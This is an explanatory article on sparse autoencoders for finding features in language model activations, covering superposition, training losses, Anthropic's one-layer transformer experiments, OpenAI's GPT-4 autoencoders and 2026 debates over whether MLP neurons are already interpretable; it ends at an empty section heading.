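# Sparse autoencoders for finding features in language models: width, sparsity and the separation of mixed meanings

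## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the vector of numbers that the language model holds for a piece of text and converts it into a longer vector in which almost every entry is zero. The numbers in the original vector often don't each stand for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in Korean or being part of a citation, but researchers hope that each nonzero entry in the longer vector does.

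Sparse autoencoders are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies of the method in language processing. They note that training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the original vector from few entries, but a good training score doesn't show whether those entries match anything the language model itself represents.

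### Activations, neurons and mixed units

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation for every token. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used for their experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

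Current language models are mostly transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the activation: each one reads the running vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. So the vector at layer $\ell$ is the token's starting vector plus every update so far:

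$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

This running total is the residual stream, a picture that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, which typically produces a much longer vector, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. (The classic function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.) The entries of the vector in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something, but there is hardly any reason to expect this of a single entry of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that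 one could multiply such a vector by an invertible matrix and reverse the change in the weights that come next. The entries would then be completely different, but the model's output would be the same.

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit like this is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic. It is not settled how typical polysemantic neurons are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite recent findings that MLP neurons can be fairly interpretable as they are.

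A polysemantic unit is different from a polysemous word, which is a word with several meanings. The neuron above is polysemantic because of how one model stores information, and no ambiguous word connects HTTP requests with Korean. A model could also keep the two senses of the English word "bank", a lender and the side of a river, in separate units. Bricken and colleagues use the example of "die", which is an article in German and refers to death or dice in English. A unit that fired only on the German article would be monosemantic even though the string has several meanings.

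### Directions and superposition

If single entries don't carry concepts, combinations of entries might. The usual proposal is that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing along feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence supports a weak version of the proposal, that some concepts are directions. They list several counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts are directions. These include features that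 spread over several interacting dimensions.

A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly has use for far more than 512 features. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which they call superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $d$, so there is room for many features, but they interfere with one another. When one feature is active, the reading along a neighbouring direction is slightly off zero even if the neighbouring feature is absent. This interference is manageable if each feature is rare, because then few features are active at once and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false readings.

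They demonstrated this in networks small enough to draw. One was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then restore all five through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A purely linear network never kept more than two, however rare the features were.

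That shows superposition is possible, but not that language models rely on it, and Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much would carry over. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

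### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder takes the weighted sum above for granted and tries to run it backwards. From the activations alone, it has to find both the directions and the strengths. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

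$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ entries. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, called latents, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from them.

Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The row determines how strongly the latent fires, which is the dot product of the row and the (centred) activation plus a bias, or zero if that sum is negative. The column is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to how strongly it fires. Together, the columns form the dictionary.

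A latent's encoder row and decoder column can be different vectors. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to match, but Bricken and colleagues let them differ and found a reason to do so. Their autoencoder had three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The three decoder columns pointed in very similar directions, but the encoder rows tilted away from one another, which kept each latent from activating on the others' kind of text. The row has to detect its feature without responding to similar ones, while the column only has to point along the feature. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two vectors.

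Training needs no labels. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a large number of activations. The squared error rewards a faithful reconstruction. The other term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. What the researcher really wants to keep small is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. But L0 gives gradient descent nothing to work with, since nudging a latent from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count where it was. The L1 penalty drops with every nudge, all the way to zero.

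The penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the simplest case. With one feature of strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss for a latent value $z$ is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 1/2$. The latent's value is then half the true strength, even though $z = 1$ would reconstruct the feature perfectly. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

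The loss as written lets the L1 term shrink without making the latents any sparser. Doubling the length of a decoder column and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because only their product matters, but it halves the penalty on that latent. Repeating this can shrink the L1 term to almost nothing without turning off any latents. The standard fix is to hold every decoder column at length 1. Bricken and colleagues at first just rescaled the columns after each training step, and got slightly lower loss when they also removed the part of each update that would have changed a column's length. A newer fix, which *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes, lets the lengths vary but penalizes $\lambda \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert z_i$, which stays the same when a column is lengthened and its latent is reduced by the same factor.

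Besides L0, two numbers come up constantly. The width is $n$, the number of latents, and the expansion factor is $n/d$; an expansion factor of 2 on a 512-entry activation gives 1,024 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Gao and colleagues report one minus this value, which is the squared error divided by the error of that constant guess. For a given width, a larger $\lambda$ reduces the number of active latents (L0) but also lowers the explained variance.

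### Why the network is wide and shallow

The dictionary is wide because of superposition. If the model stores more features than its $d$ dimensions, a dictionary with one direction per feature needs more than $d$ columns. The encoder then has to work out a long vector from a short one, and infinitely many long vectors would fit. The autoencoder uses sparsity to choose among them, looking for one with few nonzero entries.

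The shallowness is more of a choice. Finding sparse strengths for a given dictionary is an old problem, and stronger methods typically search step by step for the best combination for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several and settled on one matrix product and a ReLU, partly because they wanted to train on 8 billion activations. The other reason was that a more powerful search might find structure that the language model can't use, since the exact problem is NP-hard and the model surely isn't solving it. An autoencoder with one hidden layer is built much like an MLP layer and should have about the same ability to pick features out of superposition.

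Later work gives this worry some support. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and tested an encoder that selects its latents one after another. The encoder reconstructed the activations better by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the features used to generate them.

The approach descends from sparse coding in neuroscience. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that an algorithm that describes natural images with few active units learns units much like the simple cells of the visual cortex. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied the case of more units than input dimensions.

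### Three features in two dimensions

A toy case small enough to check by hand shows all of this. Suppose a model has activations with two entries and stores three features: citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues note that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle. So let the directions lie 120 degrees apart, with citations at $(1, 0)$, HTTP requests at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and Korean at $(-0.5, -0.87)$.

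The first coordinate, viewed alone as one would view a single neuron, is 1 for citations and −0.5 for both HTTP requests and Korean. Someone who has only this number therefore cannot tell HTTP requests from Korean.

Suppose instead that an autoencoder has three latents, each with an encoder row and a decoder column equal to a different feature direction, and that all biases are zero. Two unit vectors at 120 degrees have a dot product of −0.5, so when Korean is active at strength 1, the Korean latent computes 1 and the other two compute −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then outputs the Korean direction at strength 1, and the reconstruction is exact.

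| Active features (strength 1) | Activation | Citation latent | HTTP latent | Korean latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP requests | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Citations and HTTP requests | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are both active at strength 1, the right latents fire, but the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The citation latent gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the HTTP direction, so it fires at half strength, and so does the HTTP latent. Doubling the encoder rows would fix the reconstruction for pairs but make it twice as long as it should be for single features. If the two strengths are unequal, the autoencoder can miss the weaker feature. With citations at 1 and HTTP requests at 0.4, the HTTP latent computes 0.4 − 0.5, which is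 negative, so it doesn't fire. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and no decoder can recover them.

The result therefore depends on how often features are active on the same token. If each of three features is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 5% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of tokens, the figure is 57%.

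In this example, the L1 penalty makes training favour the triangle when features mostly occur one at a time. A dictionary with four latents pointing right, left, up and down rebuilds every possible activation exactly, so its squared error is no higher than the triangle's. But it needs two latents for Korean, at 0.5 and 0.87, which gives a penalty of $1.37\lambda$ instead of the $\lambda$ for the triangle's single Korean latent. Its left-pointing latent also fires for both HTTP requests and Korean, so it is just as mixed as the coordinate it copies.

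The example was built with a triangle to find, but we can only assume that a language model's activations contain similar structure. Cunningham and colleagues openly assume that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features" and try to learn those features. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It is also unclear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered including any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as well as "cat" does. Including only properties that humans understand would exclude whatever a model knows and we don't. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

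## A one-layer transformer: 512 neurons and up to 131,072 latents

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment that established sparse autoencoders as a method. They built a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, a language model far too small to be useful. They then trained autoencoders on the values of those neurons to test whether the latents were easier to understand than the neurons.

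In a one-layer model, it is fairly easy to work out how a latent affects the output. In a deeper model, whatever one layer computes passes through all the later layers first. Here the MLP's output goes through one normalisation step and one matrix, which produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next, so one can calculate roughly which next tokens each latent promotes. The autoencoder is not trained on this information, so the information can serve as a check on the latents. However, Bricken and colleagues warned that their results might not generalise to deeper models, because a model this simple may have unusually tidy directions.

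They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Then they recorded the neurons' values on 40 million passages and trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of the resulting vectors, without repeating any. The narrowest autoencoder has 512 latents, as many as there are neurons, and the widest has 131,072, or 256 times as many. The main series of six, from narrowest to widest, uses one L1 coefficient throughout, 0.004. (Their loss averages the squared error over the 512 entries instead of summing it, so this corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 2 in the formula given earlier.)

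Most of the analysis concerns the dictionary with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million test examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, so their ratings cover only the other 89% of the latents.

### Rating latents against neurons

Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He gave each one up to 14 points based on his confidence in an explanation, how well the activating tokens and the promoted next tokens fit it, and how specific it was.

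Many neurons seem to represent one thing if you look only at the texts on which they fire most strongly, but turn out to respond to several things when you include weaker activations. So Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal bands, drew examples from all of them and had Jermyn score each band separately. He scored 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represents.

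To cover more units, they had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each one and then use it to predict how strongly the unit would fire on new text. Claude's predictions were better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude judged from the explanation whether a unit would promote a given next token. Half of the tokens were ones the unit promotes and half were random, so guessing would get 50%. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons.

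A control experiment makes the first of these automated results hard to rely on. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. In the test of predicting activations, these latents got a higher median score than the real ones. Many of them fired on just one token, such as "span" or "file", which makes them trivial to explain. But their effects on the output made no sense. Claude's judgements about promoted tokens were at chance for the shuffled model, and Jermyn's ratings also favoured the real latents. So most of the evidence that the latents reflect something the transformer learned, and not just regularities in text, comes from their effects on its predictions.

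It is harder to say how much of the MLP the latents account for. One measure is to replace the neurons' values with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the transformer gets at predicting text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the transformer's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the MLP switched off. The 4,096 latents recover 79%, and the 131,072 recover 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues call these overestimates, because a transformer with its MLP switched off is an especially bad baseline. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so the last few percent may take far more latents than the first 79% did.

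### The Arabic-script latent

One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fires on text in Arabic script, which is used for Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. Bricken and colleagues picked this latent partly because a computer can recognise the script from its character codes, which makes the latent easier to check than most.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations on unrelated text are common across the dictionary, possibly because a latent's direction is slightly different from the one it should have.

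The latent also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired on exactly those instances. Even so, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic score for Arabic script across 40 million tokens.

The latent's effect on the output also fits this interpretation. The tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and the fragments the tokenizer uses to spell them. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the neurons' values on Arabic text, the transformer's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse. They also fed the transformer the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the transformer generated text that matched their interpretation.

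Someone who studied only the neurons would hardly notice any of this. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found one, which had only one such example. The latent's direction combines at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity is most similar to the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This spread was normal in Neel Nanda's replication, where 4% of latents were well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten, and the remaining 92% by no small group.

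Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and fitted an autoencoder to it. The second autoencoder also has an Arabic-script latent, and its activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The median latent in the first dictionary has a lower correlation, 0.72, with its closest match in the second. The median for neurons is 0.46.

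### One base64 latent becomes three

Wider dictionaries add new topics and also divide some existing ones among more latents, an effect Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. The narrowest dictionary, with 512 latents, has a single latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together cover about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

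The three latents make real distinctions. One responds more to letters and another to digits. This difference helps predict the next token because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token never has another digit after it. Both latents promote much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives far lower scores to digits. The third latent fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The clue to its rule, which was not obvious, was a strong response to "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces.

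Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has clusters of similar features, whose directions are close together because the features have similar effects on the output. A narrow dictionary has room for only one latent per cluster, while a wider one has room for several. Latents sometimes merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the divisions don't form a neat tree.

Splitting may also result from the L1 penalty, which rewards it whether or not the model makes the distinction. The second-widest dictionary has over a hundred latents that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts. Suppose that the model stores "the" and "physics text" as two perpendicular directions, and that both are active at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct this at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction by firing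 at $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. But ten words and ten contexts take 20 latents if they are separate and 100 if every combination has its own, so a wider dictionary has more room for splitting.

Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may push too far in this direction, but they think the model does represent some of these combinations. If it kept "the" and "physics" apart, it could only add up two sets of scores, one for words that follow "the" and one for words that are common in physics. A dedicated unit could make a sharper prediction. Their latents are consistent with this. The one for "the" in general mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". These examples don't settle how many of the hundred-odd versions of "the" are represented in the model and how many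 result from the penalty.

The choice of width probably matters more than the cluster picture implies. In that picture, a narrow dictionary is just a summary of a wide one. But a broad latent can fail to fire on cases that narrower latents cover, much as the Arabic latent misses "al-", and it isn't clear whether still wider dictionaries bring the broad latent back.

### Are neurons really too mixed to read?

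All of this work assumes that neurons are a poor unit of analysis, but several studies challenged that assumption in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents, and they used neurons directly to trace which parts of a model cause its output.

The broadest criticism came in October, in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for mixed neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and now thinks that he and others misread it. The best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now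 thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in a current model can be negative as well as positive, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles have "one main job", about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts these figures with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues reported.

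Cammarata attributes much of what still looks like mixing to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well call it arbitrary. But Cammarata also says the percentages depend on what you count as one thing and on how far down the range of activations you look, so the 90% is only a rough indication. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

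A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. With these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages on which a neuron fires from random text. Using the descriptions in place of a neuron's strong activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have more than one meaning.

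The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since even a vague description could often rule out random text. The result on weak activations matters more because it bears on Jermyn's ratings. He scored weak bands as well as strong ones, and if weak activations hardly affect the model's predictions, perhaps a neuron shouldn't be rated lower for being confusing there. Bricken and colleagues made a similar argument in favour of their own latents, saying that interpreting strong activations correctly matters most because they have larger effects. Either way, latents and neurons need to be judged by the same standard. A more lenient standard would help latents too, since the Arabic latent looks mediocre in its lowest range and excellent in its highest.

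It is also unclear how typical that one model is. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 out of 4,096, or 7.8%, and left one always-on expert untouched. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models don't use experts, the smallest needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, there can be a great many to read for each token.

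### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most claims about mixed neurons come from looking at what makes them fire. One collects the texts on which a neuron is most active and asks what they have in common. The alternative is to look at what the neuron does once it has fired. In the MLPs of Llama, Qwen and many other current models, the output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

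SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and it acts as a gate whose output is near zero when $g_j \cdot x$ is very negative. The activation $a_j$ depends on the input in a complicated way, because $x$ already includes the results of all the earlier layers. But the vector $w_j$ doesn't depend on the input, so neuron $j$ can only add a positive or negative multiple of $w_j$.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used this to re-examine the case against neurons, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires, the kind used in much earlier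 work, doesn't mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, so such mixing appears to be rare in practice. The test can detect it when it occurs. For example, the toy neuron that fires for two out of four features, each with its own next token, has to promote both tokens whenever it fires, so it would count as contributing two concepts.

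But the John neuron is easy to interpret only by its effect on the output. It offers a simple explanation of why the model said "John", but you can't use its activation to tell whether the model is dealing with password cracking, because a Bible question would look the same. The results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) roughly fit this. Adding neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

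The change of viewpoint can't fully explain why the neurons in the one-layer model did so badly. Jermyn's rubric included the tokens that each unit promotes, so he had some information about what the neurons add, and he still gave the median neuron a 0. The model itself probably matters, because it has only 512 neurons for everything in the Pile and the pressure to share them must be high. Cammarata would expect a small network to have coarser neurons instead of arbitrary ones, as he found when he trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neuron closest to the Arabic latent could be an example, since "text that isn't in English" is arguably one broad concept, though the neuron is still no use for picking out Arabic. The number of units doesn't fully explain the result either. The narrowest dictionary also has just 512 latents, but it has a separate one for base64, while the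 closest neuron also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses.

### The residual stream has no neurons

The 2026 studies all concern MLP neurons. Many autoencoders, including those Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and GPT-4, work on the residual stream instead, where there is little reason to expect single entries to mean anything.

Cunningham and colleagues, who worked in parallel with the Anthropic team, tested this case on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model explain latents and predict their activations, and did the same for single entries of the residual stream, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The latents scored far better in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and had almost vanished by the last layer. They also found a latent that fires only on apostrophes, whereas the single entry that best represents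 apostrophes carries different information at different strengths. So the finding that neurons are readable doesn't show that the entries of the residual stream are too.

It could still help indirectly, because the neurons write to the residual stream. Each MLP update is a sum of neuron vectors, so one could describe the MLPs' contribution to the stream by listing the neurons that produced it. This is useful only if a vector that an early layer adds means the same thing in later layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

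Such a description leaves out the token's starting vector and everything that attention adds, neither of which comes from an MLP neuron. It is also long. At 320 neurons per layer, the list for a single token has 3,200 entries after ten layers, and the Gemma results suggest that it could be longer. Many of those entries may belong together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A later layer receives only the sum of the starting vector and everything that attention and the neurons have added. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream is meant to describe that sum with a few latents, which is still necessary even if the neurons are readable.

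## GPT-2 and GPT-4: fixing the number of active latents and widening to 16 million

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-4, then one of the most capable language models. They did the same for several smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and for GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 whose activations have 768 entries. Their widest autoencoder has about 16 million latents, 128 times as many as the widest one trained on the one-layer transformer.

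Gao and colleagues expected a model with as much knowledge as GPT-4 to need a very large dictionary, but wide autoencoders are hard to train. The L1 penalty distorts the latents' values and controls the number of active latents (L0) only indirectly, and as the width grows, more and more latents stop firing. They changed the training to deal with both problems, then measured how the reconstruction error depends on the width and L0.

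They used one fairly late layer in each model (layer 8 in GPT-2 small, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4) because such a layer should contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token. They cut the text into passages of 64 tokens, which they concede may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also scaled every activation vector to length 1 so that all tokens count equally.

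### How much the L1 penalty shrinks a latent

The earlier example of shrinkage had a latent at half its true strength. The general case is just as easy to work out. Suppose a latent should have the value $a$ and actually has the value $z$. Its contribution to the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

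With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at a value of 0.9. The reconstruction is slightly wrong there, but the loss is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct value of 1.

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose a larger share of their value. If that amount is 0.1, a latent that should be 0.2 ends up at 0.1, and one that should be 0.1 ends up at zero. The decoder can't compensate with longer columns, because training holds their length at 1. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce the shrinkage but also leave more latents active.

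### Keeping the k largest latents

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and limited the number of active latents directly, using a rule that Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right)$$

With $k = 2$, TopK turns the entries 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0. The decoder is the same as before, and the main loss is just the squared error, with no penalty on the size of active latents, so there should be no shrinkage. TopK also lets you choose L0 in advance. With an L1 penalty, you have to train with several values of $\lambda$ to find one that gives the L0 you want.

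To check for shrinkage, they froze the decoder of each trained autoencoder and its choice of active latents on each token. Then they adjusted only the values of those latents, keeping them positive, to minimize squared error. If training had shrunk the latents, this should raise their values. The values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, but in TopK autoencoders they changed less and showed no overall tendency to rise.

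The adjustment reduced the error in both kinds of autoencoder but closed only part of the gap between them. Shrunken values are therefore not the only problem with the L1 penalty. The adjustment doesn't change the dictionary or which latents are active, so TopK must also improve at least one of those.

There were already other fixes for shrinkage. Gated autoencoders, which come from the same 2024 paper as the half-strength example, use one computation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly. ProLU, also known as JumpReLU, uses a threshold $\theta$:

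$$J_\theta(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $\theta = 0.3$, a value of 0.5 stays at 0.5, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 would turn it into 0.2. The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually changes nothing and occasionally makes a latent's value jump, so gradient descent needs an approximate gradient.

With 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and was about level with Gated. With L0 at 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with width. The advantage was larger still when they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 small and measured how much worse its predictions became. The corresponding GPT-4 results were similar in direction, but they were less confident in those runs.

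### Latents that stop firing

A latent that never makes the top $k$ contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the squared error and will probably stay inactive for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation, and they raise the error because the dictionary has far fewer working latents than its nominal width.

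Two changes account for most of the improvement. The first is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder row starts out pointing in the same direction as its decoder column. Each latent therefore initially responds to the direction it can help reconstruct. The two directions can then diverge during training, as they did in the one-layer model.

The second change is an extra loss that gives dead latents something to do. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the $k$ active latents failed to rebuild. Training takes the dead latents that respond most strongly to the activation, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of this error. The full loss is

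$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

This pulls dead latents towards directions that the active ones have missed, and it adds about 10% to the training compute. With both changes, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, which is still more than a million. These changes don't explain TopK's advantage over the other rules, because the autoencoders using those rules had similar or lower shares of dead latents.

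However, a latent can fire very rarely and still count as alive. Since $k$ of the $n$ latents fire on every token, the average latent fires on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens. With $k = 32$, that is once in 4,096 tokens for 131,072 latents, but only once in about 524,000 for 16.8 million. In the larger autoencoder, a latent can fire about 20 times less often than average and still count as alive. But a latent for a concept that occurs once in 20 million tokens would often count as dead even if it worked perfectly.

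### Reconstruction error as a function of width and k

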